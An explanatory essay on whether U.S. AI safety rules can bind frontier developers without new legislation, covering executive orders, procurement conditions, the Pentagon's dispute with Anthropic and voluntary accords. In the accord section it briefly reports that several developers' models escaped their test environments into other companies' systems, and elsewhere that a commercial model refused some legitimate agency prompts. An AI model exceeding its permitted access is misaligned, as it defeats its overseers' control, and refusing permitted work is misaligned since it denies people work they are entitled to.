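# Whether legislation is needed to make AI safety rules binding beyond companies with federal contracts

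## The claim, and how federal rules come to bind a company

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order telling federal agencies how to test, buy and oversee artificial intelligence. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, attended the signing and told reporters that Congress still had to pass a law so that everyone would obey, "not just people who have contracts with the government". He added that a law would "cement what the president has done" and "expand it and enhance it in ways that an executive order can't", according to Washington Technology's *Biden signs AI order but stresses need for legislation* (2023).

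At the signing, Biden told the audience, "We still need Congress to act" (White House, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, 2023). Four days earlier, Schumer had said in an interview that the administration was doing a lot, "but everyone admits the only real answer is legislative" (The Hill, *Schumer*, 2023). He expected proposals in "months-type time" (The Washington Times, 2023). The day after the signing, Schumer and three other senators from both parties met Biden to discuss a bill (Akin Gump, *"Big Four" Senators Respond to AI Executive Order*, 2023). Schumer also called the effort "about the hardest thing I've attempted to undertake legislatively" (quoted in Wilkins, Common Dreams, 2023).

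Three years later Congress has passed no law that sets safety duties for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that bills are waiting in committee and members are already describing their plans for the Congress that convenes in January 2027. In September 2026 Schumer, by then minority leader, received a letter making much the same argument, signed by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others. The signatories credit AI companies with some progress on voluntary transparency but expect it to "fall short if it is not paired with binding federal standards".

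Taken literally, Schumer's remark means that a president acting without Congress can bind only companies that sell to the government and must rely on the rest to comply voluntarily. That claim was doubtful even on the day he made it, because Biden's order also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industrial production for national defense, to demand information from developers whether or not they had a federal contract. The Center for American Progress's *The White House Chapter* lists that Act and the president's emergency powers alongside grants and contracts as tools the White House already has. Schumer was talking to reporters and probably meant more loosely that executive action cannot put lasting safety duties on every developer. That claim is much harder to refute than the literal one, which a single counterexample would disprove.

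Opponents of the order argued that Biden had exceeded the same legal limit that led Schumer to conclude that Congress should go further. One of them said in the Washington Examiner's *Biden AI executive order spurs concerns of government's private sector regulation* that "Congress legislates" and the president carries out the laws that Congress makes.

### What an executive order can do

Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines an executive order, but presidents have issued them since George Washington, and courts accept the practice. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that an order gets its legal force from a power the president already holds, either under Article II of the Constitution or by delegation from Congress. Few orders on domestic matters rest on the Constitution alone. Most, including Biden's AI order, are addressed to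 officials. Biden's order directs "executive departments and agencies" to act "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", so an agency that had no power over a private company before the order still has none.

The leading case began in April 1952, during the Korean War, when the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike. President Harry Truman believed that a stoppage would endanger national defense, so he ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued. Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act, allowed the government to seize property, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. It described the Act's procedure as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. It argued instead that the president's constitutional powers, taken together, authorized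 the seizure.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power to issue such an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself", and he found it in neither. The president's role as commander in chief did not allow him to seize private property at home to stop a labor dispute. Black had no doubt that Congress could have adopted the same policy by law, but Truman could not make that law alone.

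Courts now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case, which Richards sets out. Jackson sorted presidential acts by what Congress had done about the subject. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the act and weakest when the act goes against Congress's will. When Congress has been silent, the act falls in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends more on events than on theory. Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest group because Congress had set out its own methods of seizure and Truman had used none of them. An order that told AI developers to test their models before release, without citing a statute, would probably start in the twilight zone. The president could argue that national security justified the order, but Truman made that argument in wartime and lost.

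Citing a statute helps only if the statute grants the power being used. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that President Donald Trump had imposed under a 1977 emergency law. That law lets a president "regulate" imports, and six justices held that regulating does not include taxing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), three of them, including Chief Justice John Roberts, also relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three, including Justice Elena Kagan, thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. The major questions doctrine requires the executive to show clear authorization from Congress before it uses a power of extraordinary economic or political weight, and courts are more suspicious when an agency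 discovers the power in an old statute. Either approach would make it difficult for a president to base a licensing system for AI models on a law from 1950 or 1977. More modest uses of those laws are safer. Legal experts cited in Axios' *AI+ Government* raise a similar objection to Trump's order against state AI laws, noting that it directs the Federal Trade Commission to override state laws, a power Congress has not given the agency.

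This explains why Schumer singled out contractors. A president can command agencies, but an agency can command a company only if a statute gives it power over that company or the company consents. Companies consent when they want to sell to the government or when they choose to volunteer. So the strong claim holds wherever existing statutes don't give agencies that power, and the main disagreement is about how far those statutes reach.

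Agencies also do not always do what executive orders require. Scientific American's *Biden's Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start, Experts Say* reported that Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who followed earlier executive orders on AI, could verify that agencies had completed fewer than half of the actions those orders required. A later president can also revoke any order, as Trump did with Biden's in January 2025.

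Congress can prevent that by writing an order's terms into a statute, which is what Schumer meant by cementing it. Congress can also authorize an order after the fact. In 1923 President Warren Harding created a petroleum reserve in Alaska that took in submerged land, and it was unclear whether any statute let him include that land. The Supreme Court later held that Congress had settled the matter by acknowledging federal ownership of the reserve in the Alaska Statehood Act.

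### What makes a rule binding

On September 29, 2026, Trump announced that technology executives had signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on AI safeguards. He described their commitment as "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "going to police themselves". The accord is not legally enforceable, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* points out.

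Under a stricter definition, a rule binds a company when it places a duty on the company, someone outside the company can enforce that duty, and a breach brings a penalty. The accord may supply a duty, but it has no enforcer and no penalty. Companies do keep promises for other reasons, such as reputation, but they remain free to stop when they choose.

A contract term meets all three conditions. The company accepts the duty when it signs, the agency that buys the product can enforce it, and the usual penalty is lost business. For instance, when the Trump administration told agencies how to avoid buying AI models that give "woke" answers, Axios reported that companies' federal contracts could be at risk. But a company that dislikes the term can decline the sale. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, told Scientific American that what the government requires as a customer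 will often be "implemented across the board". That is plausible for a developer that sells one product to everybody, but contract terms place no duty on a developer with no government customers.

A regulation binds a company without its consent. Congress first passes a statute that gives an agency authority over some activity. The agency typically publishes a draft rule, takes public comments and issues a final version, which then applies to everyone the statute covers. The statute also determines who may enforce the rule and the penalties for violations. A company that objects can go to court, and a judge will strike the rule down if it exceeds the authority Congress granted. Courts review an agency's actions under an executive order in much the same way. Richards explains that the Supreme Court does not allow challengers to use the general statute on agency procedure to seek direct review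 of a president's own acts, so in practice they sue the officials who carry out the order.

A statute takes the most work to make. Both houses of Congress must pass it, and the president must sign it or two-thirds of each house must override a veto. But a single statute can set a duty, name the enforcer and fix the penalty, and it can apply to companies that never agreed to it. Congress can also leave out the enforcer or the penalty. If it told developers to publish safety plans but gave nobody the power to check the plans or fine a company that ignored them, the requirement would be law but would not bind companies in practice.

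### Three questions and three firms

Schumer's three verbs correspond roughly to three questions about any rule. Expanding the order changes whom its rules cover, enhancing it changes what they can require, such as a report to the government, a test by outsiders or a halt to a release, and cementing it changes how long they last. These can vary independently. A contract might require a great deal of one supplier for two years, while a statute might cover the whole industry for decades but require very little.

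Three imaginary companies illustrate the differences. All three are frontier developers, meaning they train frontier models, which several laws and bills define as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Firm A sells its models to federal agencies. Firm B has no federal contract but has signed the voluntary agreements with the government. Firm C has no federal contract and has not signed the agreements.

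Suppose a president orders agencies to ensure that developers test every new model, before release, for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. An agency that buys from Firm A can write the test into its next contract, and A must then run the test or give up the sale. Officials can ask Firm B to add the test to its existing promises. B may well agree, but it could drop the test a year later without being fined. Firm C can ignore the order until an agency finds a statute that lets it demand the test, and after *Learning Resources* the agency should expect C's lawyers to ask where Congress granted that power. If Congress itself required the test, with an enforcer and a penalty, all three firms would have the same duty from the same day. A new president could enforce that law weakly but could not revoke it alone.

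## Safety conditions in federal contracts

The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 gives a president most of the power to set contract terms for companies like Firm A, the imaginary developer that sells to federal agencies. Congress passed it to create an "economical and efficient system" for government purchasing. One provision, now 40 U.S.C. 121, lets the president "prescribe policies and directives" that the president considers necessary to carry out the Act. Presidents have used it to pursue aims beyond purchasing, such as fighting inflation and raising wages.

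To add a safety condition to federal contracts, the president signs an order telling agencies to include it. The Pentagon, NASA and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of the whole government, then amend the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the purchasing rules that most agencies follow. Amending the regulation normally requires public notice and comment, but an agency that needs to act faster can put the condition in its own supplement or authorize a deviation from the regulation. A contracting officer then inserts the resulting clause in the contract. If the company violates the clause, the agency can end the contract and, in serious cases, bar the company from new ones, usually for up to three years. A company that lies about its compliance to get paid can also owe triple damages under the False Claims Act.

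Many clauses also "flow down", meaning that the prime contractor (the company that deals directly with the government) must include them in its subcontracts. AI developers often sell to agencies through other companies, so these clauses could give a developer a federal safety duty through its contract with a cloud company, even if it never signs a federal contract itself. For example, the Pentagon has used special models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, through partner companies' platforms since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). However, the rulebook limits which clauses a prime contractor must pass on to sellers of ordinary commercial products, and a developer would argue that its model is such a product.

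### How closely a condition must relate to purchasing

In 1978 President Jimmy Carter wanted to slow inflation, but Congress had not given him the power to control wages or prices. He asked companies to follow voluntary limits and told agencies to deny contracts worth more than $5 million to companies that exceeded them. Labor unions sued. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the full federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, upheld the order because it had a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency in procurement. The judges reasoned that if contractors kept wages and prices down, the government would pay less over time, even if it sometimes had to turn away the lowest bidder. They did not regard the limits as compulsory, since nobody has a right to a government contract. But they warned that their decision did not give the president a "blank check".

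President Bill Clinton lost a similar case over a 1995 order that let the government refuse to deal with contractors that permanently replaced striking workers, on the theory that losing experienced people makes work worse and slower. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit struck the order down because it conflicted with federal labor law, which lets employers hire permanent replacements. The court held that Clinton could not use the government's purchasing power to take that freedom away. *Reich* probably would not stop an AI safety condition today, because no federal statute gives frontier developers a comparable freedom. It would become a serious obstacle if Congress passed a weak safety law and deliberately left everything else to the companies.

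Biden's vaccine mandate for contractors also fared badly in court. In September 2021 he ordered agencies to make contractors follow federal COVID-19 guidance, which required vaccination for most employees who worked on federal contracts or alongside people who did. The government argued that healthy workers miss fewer days, so contractors finish on time and at lower cost. Federal appeals courts in the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits upheld injunctions against the mandate, although the Eleventh narrowed one that had covered the whole country. The Sixth Circuit read the Act as covering how the government runs its own purchasing, not how efficiently its suppliers operate. The Fifth relied on the major questions doctrine. The Ninth Circuit sided with Biden but vacated its decision after he revoked the mandate in May 2023, so the Supreme Court never ruled on the question.

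Courts then split over a more ordinary condition, Biden's 2021 order raising the minimum wage on federal contracts to $15 an hour. The Tenth Circuit ruled for the order in 2024, as did the Fifth in 2025, but the Ninth ruled against it in 2024. The Fifth and Ninth Circuits had each taken the opposite side on the vaccine mandate, which the Fifth ruled against and the Ninth ruled for. The Fifth Circuit explained that a wage rule governs what an employer does, while the vaccine mandate had governed the conduct of individual employees. The Supreme Court declined to review the Tenth Circuit's decision, and Trump revoked the order in March 2025.

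An AI safety condition could fall on either side of this line. Suppose an agency requires Firm A to test the model it is buying for security flaws and wrong answers. A court would be unlikely to object, because the agency is a customer specifying the quality of its goods. Now suppose the agency requires A to test every model it trains, including models the government will never buy, for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The government would have to argue that a disaster involving any of A's models might interrupt its supply or raise its costs. A court that followed *Kahn* might accept that argument. A court that followed the vaccine decisions probably would not, because the tests would mainly benefit the public rather than the government as a purchaser. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* ranks conditions on federal funding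 among the more promising existing powers, but concludes that those powers together could not support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models.

### What the AI purchasing rules require

The White House Office of Management and Budget tells agencies how to buy AI. In April 2025 it replaced the Biden administration's guidance with two memoranda. The one on purchasing, M-25-22, directs agencies to protect government data, avoid dependence on a single vendor and favor AI made in the United States. The other, M-25-21, requires agencies to test AI before using it for decisions with serious consequences for people's rights or safety. These rules are sensible for a customer, but neither memorandum requires a developer to check whether its model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon.

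Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" deals more directly with the model's behavior, requiring agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The budget office issued detailed guidance that December. Contracts for language models must include both principles, and if a vendor fails to fix a violation and the agency cancels, the vendor pays the cost of removing the model. But the order covers only what the government buys, and its opening section says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. A future president could issue a similar order for safety, with a test for biological risk in place of the two principles, but it would apply to the same companies.

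The GSA has also been trying to write a standard clause. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), told contracting officers to insert the clause in all contracts for AI capabilities. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* interpreted the draft as also covering AI that a contractor only uses to do the work. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* warned that it might affect subcontractors and "service providers". The GSA published the draft on March 6, 2026, as part of a routine update to its standing supplier contracts. It did not use formal rulemaking, and it gave companies two weeks to comment. Companies asked for more time. The GSA extended the deadline to April 3 and left the clause out of that update, as *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* reports.

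A revised version followed on June 17, again as a proposal for public comment. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, the revision is narrower, applying only where a language model processes government data, but it would give the contractors it covers more detailed duties. A proposed clause binds nobody until an agency puts it into a contract.

### How much leverage the government has as a customer

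In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer. When Anthropic announced a funding round in February 2026, it reported revenue at an annual rate of $14 billion. The Pentagon agreement, at most about $100 million a year, was about 0.7% of that. Civilian agencies were paying even less, because Anthropic had offered Claude to all three branches of government for a nominal $1. On these figures, a large developer could reject a safety clause and lose its direct federal sales with little effect on its revenue.

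Anthropic's estimates in court are much higher because they include revenue from customers that do business with the government. It told the court that the measures the government announced in February and March 2026 would, if they stood, cut its revenue from Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic has reason to estimate its losses generously because it is suing over them, but the government still seems to have far more leverage through the other companies that want federal contracts than through its own spending on AI.

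### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Those measures followed a disagreement about Anthropic's terms, which had always barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the company's two lawsuits, found that these two limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically, and once it had delivered a model it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or shut the model down. The Pentagon worked under these terms for two years and gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance during that time.

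In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with a term allowing "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required a similar term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that legislators had not foreseen what AI could do when they wrote the existing surveillance laws. On February 24 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

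Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. Section 3252 of the military code, which Congress enacted in 2011, lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 provides a similar power that can extend across the government. Challenges under the two statutes go to different courts, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

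On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything in the Section 3252 case. That law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a system, and Lin held that a supplier arguing openly about contract terms does not fit the definition. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps, such as explaining to Congress why milder measures would not work. The official who wrote the risk assessment was also negotiating the contract, and the day after the designation he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close". Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them, and had denied it due process. But she found that Anthropic had not shown that the president lacked constitutional authority to tell agencies to stop using a product. The government can still choose another vendor, as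 long as it isn't retaliating.

The D.C. Circuit heard the challenge under the 2018 Act and reached the opposite result. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, citing an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reported that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in early June. Two of the three judges upheld it on September 25 in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously Hegseth's worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s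 blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the Act's definition of a supply chain risk.

The ruling may not last. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words suggest that it had other threats in mind. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic warns that companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. As of November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear it.

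A company that refuses the government's terms therefore has some protection, but it risks losing more than the sale. Nobody has forced Anthropic to supply Claude without its two limits. So far, though, it has been excluded from Pentagon contract work, even as a subcontractor, and has spent most of a year in court. Another developer could reasonably decide that two limits are not worth that. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified Pentagon systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Companies outside the dispute are also worried. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, objects that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

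The Pentagon was also using its purchasing power to loosen a developer's limits, the opposite of what Schumer had in mind. The 1949 Act does not favor strict safety terms over lax ones. Its test is economy and efficiency, and a customer can plausibly say that a product with fewer restrictions is more useful. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that a supplier should not keep control over lawful military uses of a system that missions depend on. That position is reasonable on weapons policy, because elected officials have a better claim than a supplier to set it.

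Agencies sometimes have a good reason to want fewer restrictions. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. But an agency with worse reasons could make the same request. A developer can sign away its own policy but generally not a duty imposed by Congress.

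### Whether a condition can cover a contractor's whole business

Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic would have restricted what thousands of contractors did outside their federal work. In court, the government conceded that the ban had no statutory basis and did not defend it. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) compares the ban with a provision of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 aimed at the Chinese company Huawei. In that provision, Congress expressly barred contractors from using certain telecommunications equipment even in their non-federal operations.

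The surviving designation is much narrower. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the 2018 Act can apply across the government, but the Pentagon's use of it against Anthropic covers only Pentagon contracts. The rules concern how a contractor performs federal work, so a defense company that cannot use Claude on a covered contract can still use it for commercial customers.

Presidents have sometimes imposed company-wide conditions without such an explicit statute. Carter's wage and price limits covered a contractor's whole business. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson ordered contractors not to discriminate in employment, including in jobs unrelated to federal work, and that order lasted until Trump revoked it in January 2025. A company-wide safety condition may therefore be possible. But Carter's order was clearly connected to what the government paid, and Johnson's was in line with civil rights laws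 Congress had already passed. A rule about models the government never buys would have neither advantage, and several courts have become stricter since *Kahn*.

The First Amendment also limits conditions that concern speech. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government may define the program it pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside it. That case involved grants, but a contract term about the answers a developer's public chatbot gives would invite the same objection.

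Even a lawful condition may change little outside the government's own purchases. Marchant's prediction that developers will often apply the government's requirements "across the board" depends on their selling everyone the same product. Anthropic already has a separate line for national security customers, Claude Gov, with fewer usage restrictions and lighter monitoring than the commercial version. Firm A could likewise add safeguards to its government model and leave its public one unchanged. Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to confine to the government version, because versions built on the same underlying model will probably share those abilities. But unless the contract covered Firm A's whole business, the firm would have to act on a bad result only in the version it sells to the government. Also, by the time the government signs a contract to buy a model, the developer may already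 have used it internally for months.

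## Voluntary agreements with the government

A president can ask any developer for voluntary commitments, including developers that sell nothing to the government, and the commitments can cover models the government will never buy. Voluntary agreements therefore seem to avoid both weaknesses of contract terms. Biden and Trump have both relied on them. Firm B, the hypothetical developer that has no federal contract and signs whatever the government proposes, could have joined four separate arrangements.

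### The 2023 commitments

On July 21, 2023, three months before Biden signed his AI order, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024. According to the summary in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House announced alongside the first commitments that it was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation, so it did not present the commitments as a substitute for law.

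*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) groups the companies' promises under safety, security and public trust. For safety, the companies agreed to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous abilities (red-teaming), and to share information about risks with governments and each other. For security, they agreed to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy of the model, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The remaining four commitments covered labels for AI-generated content, public reports on what models can do, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

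The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and it listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among those existing models. A company that trailed the leaders could sign it and have no obligations for its next model. In September the White House changed the wording for the new signatories so that the promises applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best. The White House did not set up any way to monitor what the companies did or to inform the public.

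The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. They had made the commitments at Biden's request but separately from his order, so the commitments remained in place, at least formally, after Trump revoked the order.

### Testing agreements with CAISI

In 2023 the companies promised outside testing but did not settle who would do it. In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration later turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) describes the change as part of a shift in federal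 attention from AI safety to AI security. In May 2026 the government signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

These agreements let government testers examine a model while its developer can still fix it, which is more concrete than a general promise to share information. But CAISI has no power to regulate, so it cannot require a developer to sign or block the release of a model that does badly in testing.

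The public also learns little from the agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the ones with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier companies. The May agreements partly fixed the gap in coverage, but transparency got worse. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The government, like a company, can evidently change its side of a voluntary arrangement with ease.

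### The order of June 2026

Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, on June 2, 2026. It asks developers for up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release. A draft that he abandoned in May would have asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs a group of agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model reaches the threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model". Participating developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies while it is still in development. If it does, they can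 give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to "other trusted partners", whom they and the government choose together. The Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of such partners.

The 30 days count back from the release to those partners, which may come well before the public release. The order sets no minimum time between the two releases.

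The definition is also based on hacking ability rather than the usual measure, computing power, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order. Since the threshold is classified, outsiders cannot tell which models the order covers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers check the assessments and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Secrecy about the tests is easy to defend because a detailed list of dangerous hacking skills would help attackers, but the reason for keeping the partner criteria secret is less clear.

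The final clause of Section 3 of the order prevents the section from being read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause reassures developers but changes little legally, because no order could create such a requirement without a statute. It also limits only what officials can do under Section 3, so it would not remove any power an agency had under another law to stop a release.

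According to the Congressional Research Service, the arrangement could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem.

The order gave agencies until August 1 to design the framework for these reviews. On August 3 a White House official said it "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). White House staff went over it with companies the next day, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would see the details. One reaction appears in the headline of Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model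 evaluation framework*. The White House had still not published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Some of the framework's contents have leaked. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the framework covers only closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. Two people who knew about the August meeting said that the administration would not, for now, ask for tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This gap is strange from a safety point of view, because a developer can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards after release but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Testing before release therefore matters more for open models.

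It is also unclear how voluntary the framework is. TechTarget (2026) questions whether it is voluntary for companies that work with federal agencies or are bidding for contracts. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, goes further in the article by 高, arguing that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. Two events in June provide some evidence for this. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take two models offline, and later that month OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners at the government's request.

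A developer that has watched this happen might well volunteer. But it would do so because the government might use another legal power, so the pressure would be only as strong as that power. The developer would also have trouble knowing what the government expected. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its criteria for judging models. They complained of shifting instructions and urged the White House to work with Congress on a public set of federal rules.

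### The White House accord of September 2026

The idea for the most recent agreement came from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, according to news reports collected in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg talked with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner in late September, then sent a draft to other executives. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support for it, and administration officials helped shape the text. On September 29, Trump and the executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI).

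*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the corporate signatories. The companies had reason to want such a document, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently disclosed that their models had gone beyond their test environments, in some cases into other companies' systems.

The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

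- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- **An internal review team.** This team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
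- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent body assesses whether the controls are working.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company acts on them.

The four-layer structure is sensible and resembles the way large companies oversee their accounts. But it covers who checks the controls and doesn't specify how good they must be. A company could set itself a low standard, hire an auditor to confirm it met that standard, and satisfy all four layers. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which may eventually fill that gap.

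The accord has no enforcer, penalty or timeline, Stan reports. Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety but did not name any members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He called the companies' commitment "morally binding" and compared the document to a constitution, which, unlike the accord, courts can enforce.

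The signatories commit to the measures for now, and the text acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn them into laws or regulations. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls this reference vague, and people close to the accord already disagree about what should follow it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as a finished achievement and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

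Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed to the text. Both companies had made the 2023 commitments. Only five of the sixteen companies that made those commitments signed the accord; the sixth signatory, xAI, had not made them. Most of the companies that did not sign do not compete at the frontier, so their absence matters less than Microsoft's. Microsoft agreed in May to let the government test its models, but it has not promised the audits and board oversight in the accord. A developer can therefore be Firm B under one agreement and Firm C, the developer that signs nothing, under another.

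### Whether companies keep these promises

The best evidence concerns the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models. They looked for evidence in what each of the sixteen companies had published by December 31, 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

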